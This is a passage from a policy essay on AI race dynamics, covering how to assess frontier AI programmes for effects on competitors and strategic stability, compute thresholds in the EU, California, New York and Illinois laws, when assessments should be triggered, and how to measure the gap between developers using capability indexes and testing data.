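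Many of the critics were complaining that Anthropic seemed to have gone back on an earlier assurance. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", but that this was never a hard public commitment. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* contrasted that impression with the Claude 3 launch announcement, in which Anthropic claimed new industry benchmarks and better results than its peers on most common tests. People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier, because some thought it was roughly level with versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI already sold.

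Whether Anthropic misled an investor is a separate question from whether it made OpenAI hurry. Riggs reasons about the second question better than most, because he names a rival and a baseline and says where the lost time would come from. But he was guessing about OpenAI's plans, and he admitted that only its employees could answer some of his questions. Settling the matter would have required OpenAI's release date and testing schedule from before the launch and from a few weeks after it.

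An assessor inside Anthropic would have had the same problem before the launch. They could still have compared the planned launch with a later one, or with one that put less emphasis on the benchmark results. They could also have asked whether Anthropic's policy on advancing the frontier was clear enough for outsiders to rely on.

### Can anyone foresee the change?

One good reason to doubt this kind of assessment is that the Senate committee and the critics who predicted the neutron warhead's effects reached very different conclusions. With AI, the effects may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the relationship between AI and stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of the systems, so a forecast that was right when the board voted could be wrong by the time the model is ready.

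AI is also harder to inspect than a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable measurement that would show in advance what harm an AI system could do.

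Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. Goldstein and Salib argue that a truce makes more sense the closer two countries are in AI. But *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which presents a formal model, finds that rivals who discover they are close may cut corners on safety to win. Both could be true, since Goldstein and Salib are advising governments that could reach an agreement, while the model describes competitors racing without one. An assessor would have to know which situation the rivals were in.

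On the other side, some past forecasts needed little secret information. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued in *Scientific American* that defences against ballistic missiles would not protect either superpower and would lead both to build more offensive missiles. They could argue this without seeing the Soviet general staff's plans, because a country that depends on some of its missiles getting through has an obvious reason to build more if the other side can shoot some of them down. Altmann says that arguments like these played a role in the 1972 treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Because of the treaty, the forecast was never fully tested, so its record is less impressive than it looks.

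This kind of reasoning will be harder for a frontier AI programme. The purpose of a missile defence was clear, whereas a general-purpose model could matter to a rival for dozens of reasons or for none. But an assessor may not need a full forecast. The fictional board in the first section could choose between an announced and a quiet programme if it knew only which would make the foreign rival hurry more, and not whether the difference was two months or five. An assessor can credibly forecast how one named competitor will change its schedule in the next year, but not the risk of war in 2035.

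### Can a written assessment alter the decision?

The American statements hardly ever did, partly because their authors wanted the programmes funded. Authors without that interest would still face obstacles. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing AI labs that each have private evidence of an imminent danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, the labs are so afraid of losing their position that they act only when the risk is very high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Sharing evidence selectively to make the danger look worse damages trust in shared evidence. A lab is most likely to believe its rival's warning when the lab is close to being able to check the evidence itself.

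These results come from a model, and nobody has observed them in real labs. But the worry about trust seems realistic. If the leading company published an assessment concluding that everyone should slow down, the company in second place would wonder whether this was safety advice or a way for the leader to stay ahead.

Outside assessments seem to have mattered in at least one case. In 1983 President Reagan proposed using beam weapons in space to defend against nuclear missiles. A large study by the American Physical Society found in 1987 that crucial parts of the system needed to improve by several orders of magnitude, and that weapons in space would threaten satellites. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also raised doubts. Altmann considers these studies important factors in the decisions of the late 1980s and early 1990s to move away from beam weapons and from full nationwide protection.

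The missile defence studies are a mixed precedent for AI. They took years to have an effect, while an AI training programme could be finished within months. Other missile defence work continued, and President Trump revived the aim of full protection in 2025. It is also hard to tell how much of the studies' influence came from their warning about stability and how much from their finding that the system would not work. Officials are probably quicker to abandon a weapon that fails than one that works and alarms the enemy. Someone assessing an AI programme will usually have to make the less persuasive argument, that the system works but threatens stability.

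That makes the third premise the weakest of the four. An assessment is unlikely to stop a programme that its sponsors badly want. It has a better chance of changing how the programme is run, such as how much the developer discloses or how long it tests, if its findings come before those decisions are made.

### Is it worth the cost?

The case for speed has powerful supporters. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how far an AI system does what people intend.) His orders concerned the use of AI in military systems, but politicians and lobbyists make the same argument about AI companies. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if a rival is about to gain a large military advantage,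 a two-month delay for an assessment could do more harm than the assessment prevents.

An assessment need not add two months to the schedule, though. If the fictional company needs six months to plan its data centre, it can complete an eight-week assessment during that time. The assessment would delay the company only if it acted on the findings. So the objection that assessments slow development is mostly an objection to restraint, and judging it requires knowing what could be gained and lost.

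Goldstein and Salib compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets 50 million dollars and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but if both runners start at the beginning, they should agree to call off the race.

Suppose winning is worth 50, losing −100 and a cancelled race 0. A runner with a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5, and should run. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected value is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25, and cancelling the race is better. The runner breaks even with a two-in-three chance. But a runner who stops alone loses and gets −100, so without an agreement, even a runner with a 50 per cent chance should keep going.

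Much of the argument about racing is a disagreement over one or other of these numbers.

**Is an agreement possible?** Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a workable agreement is not possible. They expect China to sign one and cheat, while American law would make American companies obey. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also argue that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons covered, while a cheating opponent kept learning. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China and its allies advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

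Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification, at least for a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything). They think such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and that verification has tended to work under those conditions. Dodge and Hochberg think military and commercial AI are indistinguishable. This disagreement is factual, and who is right may depend on whether the project is a giant training site or a small team adapting an existing model.

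Arbel and Tokson think the race image is wrong because AI development has no finish line. The Moon landing settled the space race, they argue, but a lead in AI lasts only until others copy it. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips, but these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also doubt that AI systems will widen a lead by improving themselves, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong about this, AI development might have something like a finish line.

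In an assessment, their argument can count both for and against delaying a programme. If a lead is worth little, a programme loses little by delaying. But if rivals copy everything quickly, holding back one programme may also achieve little, unless it is the one that others would copy. The research group AI Impacts adds that people may be rushing to build AI even though rushing does not best serve their own interests. An assessor who finds a rival in a hurry should therefore not conclude that the rival has no alternative.

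Katzke and Futerman also dispute the value of winning a race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, they argue, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A government could avoid this only if its rivals did not know about the project, did not understand the stakes, or thought they could still win. Losing control of the system would also be disastrous, because it would by assumption be able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If the government kept control, whoever ran the system would hold enormous power at home, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

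This reasoning is persuasive only to people who accept the assumption. A country that wants a modest lead in useful AI can ignore most of it. But it gives an assessor a good test of consistency. If a programme's sponsors promise decisive superiority to win funding, the assessor should assume that foreign governments have heard the promise too, and should not describe the programme as harmless to stability.

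In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to get safely through the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), however it unfolds. They want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than race or restrict the pace of development.

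Resilience would make losing the footrace less harmful. If the loser's payoff is −30 instead of −100, the runner with an even chance expects 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 10 from racing and −30 from stopping alone. Stopping alone is now 40 worse than racing, down from 75, so there is less pressure to race out of fear. But racing now also beats a truce, which is still worth 0. Resilience could therefore make a frightened government less likely to race and an ambitious one more likely to. A rival might also see the new countermeasures as a build-up, so a resilience programme could need its own assessment.

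### Disclosure and one-sided restraint

An assessment takes time and may also give rivals useful information, because explaining how a programme would affect them requires describing what it is likely to achieve. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that knowledge of each other's capabilities can help when competitors turn out to be far apart, because they then compete less. It does harm when they turn out to be close and a small lead largely decides the winner. When a lead matters less, openness is better on balance. It would therefore be a mistake to publish every assessment or to keep every one secret.

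Publishing an assessment can have benefits that a developer would overlook. The State Department used to publish unclassified versions of its yearly New START reports, and NTI considers them a useful signal to Russia about American priorities and complaints. A public AI assessment could reassure a foreign government in the same way, if that government believed it.

The remaining objection is that an assessment slows only the side that makes it. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about treaties applies more strongly here, because a treaty at least places some obligation on the other side. Suppose the fictional company assesses its programme, decides to wait three months, and sees its less careful competitor take the lead. The company has then lost customers and influence, and the world may be no safer.

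Defenders of assessment can reply that it is meant to compare alternatives, not to commit anyone to restraint. If waiting would only hand the lead to a reckless rival, the assessment should show that, and it could even recommend going faster. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of cutting off China's chips depends on a forecast of this kind, because it is wise only if China cannot find a way around the cutoff. Arbel and Tokson note that Chinese developers are already under pressure to use computing power more efficiently, and tighter controls might push them further.

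A developer can keep competing while openly calling for a collective slowdown. A commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* argued that Anthropic could stay in the race while asking governments for a worldwide pause and trying to agree with other labs to slow down. An assessment could support such an offer by setting out what the company would do if its competitors did the same.

Some defenders of leading companies go further and claim that a safety-minded leader makes everyone safer, because it can use its lead for extra testing and others may copy its safety policies. Riggs thought OpenAI had done so to some extent, but also recorded the worry that others would copy methods that do not work and feel safe when they are not. The company policies that GovAI examined also allow competitors to copy weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones.

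The claim is also convenient for the people who make it, since few developers consider themselves reckless. An assessor can make it testable by asking the company to write down, before the programme starts, how many months of its lead it would give up for safety and under what conditions. A company that expects to give up none may still have commercial reasons to lead, but it cannot claim extra caution as a benefit of its lead.

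## Choosing which programmes to assess, and when

Nobody could assess every AI model that developers train, so a law or company policy needs a trigger, which is a rule for which programmes must be assessed and when. Lawmakers have written triggers for frontier AI, but they designed them to address harms other than arms races and war.

California's law lists sensible criteria for a trigger. Officials who review its definitions each year must consider how simple the test is, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check the result, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. A trigger for race and stability assessments must also identify the programmes that rivals would react to.

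### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions "materially identical".

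| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | No revenue test | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Enacted; safety-framework duties start 1 January 2028 |

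The European Commission can now inspect AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The dates for the two newest US state laws come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also use the 10²⁶ threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But there was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) described the states' lead in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

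The state laws aim to prevent a "catastrophic risk", which they define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition would not cover a competitor halving its safety tests out of fear of the model. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, although a foreign government may worry most about what the American armed forces will do with a model.

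The revenue test has a different purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some companies from burdensome rules in order to protect innovation. High revenue shows that a developer can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer's next programme will cause alarm.

An assessment trigger copied from any of these laws would have missed DeepSeek's R1. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put its training at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold and one twenty-fifth of the American one. Yet Meta reportedly responded to R1 by setting up teams to reverse-engineer it.

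### Money and computing power

A funding commitment is often the earliest sign of a programme, since a board has to commit the money before construction starts. Using funding to trigger an assessment catches big announcements, including those for data centres that never get built but still worry a rival, though it misses cheap breakthroughs.

It is also easy to evade. A developer can rent computing capacity, let a partner own the data centre, or split one programme across several budgets. The dollar thresholds of 1975 had the same weakness. Staats found that officials picked weapons programmes from individual budget lines, so a programme spread over several lines could look like several small ones.

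Lawmakers have moved away from cost thresholds. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. New York's original law covered developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million altogether, but the legislature replaced this with the revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The revenue test is worse for assessing races, because a start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties, as would a government laboratory.

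Training compute is a more direct measure of the programme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours it because it is objective and lets regulators act early. The paper notes that some proposals also limit a computing cluster's speed, for example to 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days if it ran perfectly. A speed threshold could therefore apply when a company plans a data centre, before it has decided what to train there.

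Developers can get a frontier model in several ways while staying under a training threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model use much more computation when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, and notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

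The American laws deal with part of this. New York and California count later fine-tuning towards the total, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York's original text also covered distilled models that cost over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the state has since adopted California's approach, which doesn't mention them. None of the laws counts the computation a model uses to answer, even though o1 relied on it and is the best-known example of a programme that may have changed rivals' plans.

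### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If so, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁶ ÷ 3² = 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A model with that capability would then be far below the American threshold and just above the European one. If the factor is six, the model would need only 10²⁶ ÷ 6² = 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

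The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At the top of that range, the two-year figure would be 2.8 × 10²², 400 times lower than at the bottom. The rate could also rise if AI systems take over much of the research that produces these savings. A formula that lowers the threshold by a set amount each year could therefore be badly wrong within two years.

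Drift affects a race assessment differently from a safety law. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a small company reproduces it cheaply two years later, but by then the leading developers have moved on and the copy probably won't make them hurry. For race effects, a fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, catching more and more programmes that no rival cares about. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

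A relative threshold would suit the purpose better. It could cover any programme that plans to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This threshold would rise with the frontier, but developers often keep the size of their runs secret, so a company might not know whether it was covered. An efficient newcomer could also stay below the threshold. Some effects on the risk of war also depend on a system's absolute ability. For example, a system that can find hidden missiles threatens them even if better systems exist.

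### Capability, military customers and the gap to rivals

A trigger based on measured capability would catch efficient models that use little compute, but developers can measure a model only once it exists. *Toward a Global Regime* also argues against using evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk. A developer could evade the trigger by testing rarely or making little effort to find out what the model can do.

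Capability is more useful as a later alarm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one for a company whose AI is speeding up its own AI research. It takes two of the company's models, with capability scores C₁ and C₂ and dates t₁ and t₂, and calculates the rate of improvement:

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times a baseline rate and the models are at least three months apart. Suppose the baseline is 1 point a month. A company whose score rises by 20 points in four months has an r of 5 points a month, so it crosses the threshold. If it instead produces a new model every two months, each 10 points better than the last, successive models are too close together to compare. The paper's rule therefore also allows comparison with an earlier model, which again gives a rise of 20 points in four months. Ideally, the rule would date each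 model from the end of training, because a company could otherwise hide a jump by delaying release.

A military purpose or customer is an obvious reason to assess a programme, and a signed contract gives a clear date for doing so. But this trigger misses general-purpose models that the armed forces adopt only after they are finished. A developer can also avoid assessment by selling through a contractor or a civilian agency, or by postponing the contract. In the 1970s, officials considered only the programmes of the Pentagon and the energy agency, although Staats noted that the CIA and NASA might have relevant ones. A modern assessment process would need to cover at least intelligence agencies and contractors as well.

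Of the possible triggers for an assessment, the expected change in the gap to rivals is closest to the assessment's purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a figure that puts American models about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. A programme likely to lengthen or shorten that lead by 3 months deserves attention. This trigger could catch an efficient newcomer that the others miss. It would miss a programme that frightened a government without changing the gap, such as a huge unexplained data centre.

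Estimating the gap requires much of the forecasting that the assessment is supposed to do. A sponsor could also avoid an assessment by claiming that rivals already had the same method. The third trigger in the 1975 law depended on a similar judgement of significance, and it produced no statements in the first two rounds.

A programme's budget or compute is better for initial screening because both are known early. Programmes that this screening misses can be added if they have a military customer or show a sudden jump in capability. The expected change in the gap between rivals can then help decide which of these programmes need a full assessment.

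### Four points at which an assessment could fall

A programme is easiest to change when assessors know least about it. The fictional company with the 6-billion-dollar programme illustrates the problem. Suppose it takes 12 months to build the data centre and 4 to train the model, and then uses the model internally for 2 months before release. (The figures in the table are fictional too.)

| Start of | Month | Spent, in billions of dollars | What assessors have learned | What the company can still change |
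|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0 | 0.1 | Planned size and cost | Whether to build, how much, what to announce |
| Training | 12 | 4.5 | Training plan, rivals' first reactions | Method, size of the run, what to disclose |
| Internal use | 16 | 5.6 | Test results | Who uses the model and for what, further testing |
| Release | 18 | 5.8 | Results of internal use | Date, access and publicity |

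By month 12 the company has spent three-quarters of its money, and the board will be reluctant to hear that the programme should have been smaller. By month 18 the assessors know the model well but can influence little except its release.

Officials disagreed in the 1970s about how early to assess weapons programmes. The Pentagon and the energy agency wanted to exempt most research, especially at the conceptual stage, while the arms control agency wanted to raise its concerns early enough to influence a weapon's design. Congress had left the matter unclear. A House committee had asked for analysis of programmes with far-reaching implications, but also wanted to spare exploratory research from exacting requirements. Staats accepted that analysing some conceptual work might be unproductive, but thought officials should not exclude early development, because harmful features are often harder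 to remove later.

Data centre construction is an attractive point at which to assess a programme because rivals can see it, but it does not leave much time. Finke reports that the fastest plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre allow 12 months, and that one company completed a frontier data centre in about 4. A data centre also may not correspond to a single programme, because its owner may use it for several models or to serve customers. A developer that rents its computing capacity never reaches this stage.

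The start of training is more dependable, since every new model has one. California's law already treats someone who has "initiated the training" of a large enough model as a frontier developer. At this stage, an assessor knows which model the company plans to build but not how well it will work.

Internal use of a model is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. It matters most when the model can speed up AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* points out that developers can put better training algorithms straight into their next training runs, and that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early. If a company used an unreleased model that doubled its research speed for six months, it would do twelve months' work and gain six months on a rival that continued at the old pace. The 7-month lead that Finke describes would grow to 13 months before an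 assessment triggered by release had started.

California's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already cover catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models, but neither addresses whether that use would widen a lead or alarm another government. An assessment of race effects could be required when staff first use a model for research beyond testing it, although a developer might delay the assessment by describing ordinary research as testing.

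Definitions of release can have a similar loophole. California's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. This exclusion is reasonable for safety testing, but a company could call a large customer trial an evaluation.

Two assessment dates would probably be enough for most large programmes. The company would make the first assessment before committing to computing capacity, when it can still choose the programme's size and how to announce it. It would update the assessment before internal use, when it has test results. A company that rents its capacity would make the first assessment before signing the contract or starting training.

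### Short screening before a full assessment

Hundreds of models are above the threshold, and fully assessing all of them would waste effort. The old arms control agency spent about 250 hours on each statement in the second round. At that rate, 200 assessments would take 50,000 hours. Screening all 200 programmes for 10 hours each, then fully assessing one in ten, would reduce the total to 7,000 hours, with 2,000 for screening and 5,000 for full assessments.

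Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with two thresholds that could be adapted for race assessments, although its purpose is to prevent superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Race assessments could use two much higher thresholds, with the lower one triggering screening and the upper one a full assessment. Programmes between the two would get a full assessment only if the screening found a reason for one.

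The screening could cover whether the programme would prove a new method that others could copy, whether the company will use the model for AI research, whether a military or intelligence agency is involved, and what rivals will be able to see. A decision not to assess a programme should come with a reason, which the old list of 76 weapons programmes lacked. Staats usefully suggested giving officials some freedom to choose which programmes to analyse, but requiring them to report the criteria they used.

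Random checks of the programmes screened out would also help. If assessors screened out 180 of the 200 programmes, they could examine a random 18 of these in full, which would take another 4,500 hours. Finding serious effects in 3 of the 18 would suggest that the screening had missed about 30 programmes.

### Assessing related programmes together

Suppose a company trains three models with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each and runs them together as one system. No single model reaches the American threshold, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Adding up everything a developer and its affiliates train in a year would make such splitting pointless. The state laws already add up affiliates' revenue, but not the compute of separate models. Preventing all splitting would need more intrusive rules, such as the ban Scher and colleagues propose on groups of more than 16 leading AI chips, or their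 equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

Programmes can also affect each other. A large data centre, a research assistant for internal use and a defence contract might each look harmless, but together they could convince a foreign government that the company was building a weapon. In 1978, Congress allowed grouped statements on weapons for a similar reason.

But if the group is too large, the assessment becomes an essay about national AI policy, and a board can't use it to decide about one model. A harmful programme could also escape notice among several mild ones. A yearly review of a developer's plans, with a short supplement for each major programme, would avoid most of these problems. The second round of arms control statements included a similar overview, written mainly by the State Department. Staats thought the overview was the round's only major improvement.

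### Reassessment after a surprise

An assessment written before construction rests on guesses about the model, the rivals and the customers. The assessors should therefore write down which events would make them reopen it, such as a rival releasing a comparable model months early, someone stealing the company's model, or a defence ministry becoming a customer. For the model itself, they could use the test in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to alert them if research inside the company suddenly accelerated.

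The trigger also needs revision, and legislatures may be too slow to revise it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a year's delay makes the threshold six times too high for that capability. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposed a federal plan to restrict state AI laws for three years: "three years is a lifetime in AI". Even at the threefold rate, the compute needed would fall 27-fold in that time.

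## Measuring competitive pressure between developers and between states

Assessors cannot measure competitive pressure directly, so they have to infer it from what developers and governments do when they fear falling behind. They have to start recording before the programme begins, because rivals' normal behaviour is hard to establish once they have reacted. Assessors can usefully record how close the contest is, how fast the competitors move, how much care they take, and what they intend to do if a rival gets ahead.

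Finke suggests criteria for judging when states could relax an AI treaty, and two of them also work well for indicators of competitive pressure. An indicator should stay accurate even when people with money at stake try to manipulate it, and outsiders should be able to verify it. He expects these criteria to conflict, and they do when measuring competitive pressure. Anyone can look up a release date, but it reveals little about how much a company fears its rivals. The company's testing schedule reveals more, but outsiders usually can't see it.

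### How close the contest is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those later leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

Competition has clearly become tighter, but the seven-week figure exaggerates how much, because it is based on models rather than developers and includes any gain in score, however small. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top model in Epoch's data changed six times, and four of those times OpenAI was replacing its own model. Google took the lead once, in November, and kept it for 23 days.

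Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, which can change which company was ahead. In its data from late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9, so Google would have led for two more weeks that February. In the June data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1 and never led. The order of the newest models also differs between editions. The June data put OpenAI's best model at 161.3 and Anthropic's at 161.0, while ProPakistani reported an edition with Anthropic ahead by 161 to 160. Since the margin of error for each runs from about 158 to 170, an assessor can say that the two companies were level but not which was ahead.

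For competition between states, Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

This lag grows until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops abruptly. Epoch's rule, applied to its June 2026 scores, puts Chinese developers six months behind on 18 May. The next day Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag fell to a little over five months. By the end of June it had risen to more than six and a half months, because no Chinese developer had released anything better. An assessor who compares only two dates could therefore conclude that a rival is catching up or falling behind, depending on the dates chosen. Averaging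 the lag over several months avoids this.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their lag behind the leading models shows how long a lead lasts before everybody has access to similar capabilities. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged 4 months and 8 points from January to May 2026. The 4-month figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as caught up unless the older model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is 6 months. As a rough check, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

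Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

### Developers' own scores

The choice of tests can greatly affect the measured gap between developers. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that were not public, and estimated the lag at about eight months. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44 and 78.

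CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, so an assessor might suspect its choice of tests too. But Epoch's index gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.7 points, almost the same as GPT-5, which is also the model CAISI thought it most resembled.

SPAR (2026), an unsigned project page that compares 194 pairs of results, finds that developers' own scores average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also finds that the size of the US-China gap varies almost fivefold depending on the measure used.

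Journalists often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret because it shrinks as both sides approach full marks on a test, even if one is still just as many months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3 per cent. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

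Sources differ on how close Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is to the leading American models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes it as practically matching Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest leading models at cyberattacks. Both could be right, since a model can be good at general work and weaker at hacking. The cyberattack finding matters more for assessing strategic stability.

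People respond to the gap they believe exists, which may differ from any measured gap. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though repeated tests have shown it months behind. An assessor should therefore record the perceived gap separately, perhaps by asking officials and executives for a numerical estimate.

### Speed

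Release intervals are easy to collect, but shorter ones don't necessarily mean that a company is hurrying, because each release may be a smaller improvement. In Epoch's data, Anthropic released six Claude Opus models between May 2025 and May 2026, at intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. The 73-day interval brought a gain of 5.9 points on the index, while the last two intervals, 112 days in all, brought only 2.7 points combined. Anthropic was releasing more often in smaller steps. Twelve days after the last of these models, it released Claude Fable 5, from a different product line, and gained another 2.7 points. It is safer to track each company's best score over time and use release dates only as supporting evidence.

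Spending plans come earlier than releases and are harder to undo. Company accounts, chip orders and planning applications are the obvious sources. But a company may buy more computing power to meet customer demand rather than to keep up with a rival. An announced total can also include ordinary cloud services, or data centres that the company never builds. Between states, the more useful figure may be how much computing power each side already has. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. A Chinese developer with so little to spare may be unable to speed up even if it badly wants to, so its failure to respond would not show that it was under no pressure.

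### Care

The evidence on care is the weakest of the four, although it matters most to anyone worried about accidents. Brundage observed that outside testers had days or weeks with new models in 2025, which is useful but covers only part of the testing. No developer appears to regularly publish its total testing time or the number of people working on safety.

Some machine-written wikis give exact percentages by which competition has supposedly shortened safety testing. These figures have no known primary source, so an assessor should not use them, even as a rough guide.

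Testing time would be an imperfect measure even if companies published it. Suppose a company used to test for ten weeks with 20 people and now tests for six weeks with 40. The calendar time has fallen by 40 per cent, but the work has risen from 200 person-weeks to 240. More people can't always replace time, since some problems appear only after long use. So an assessor would want both the calendar time and the person-weeks, and a list of the problems testers found that the company hadn't fixed by release.

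Delayed releases are also ambiguous evidence of caution, because a company may have to hold a model back when it cannot get enough chips. The pauses by some American developers in 2026 are better evidence, because the companies gave safety reasons at the time.

### What governments and companies intend

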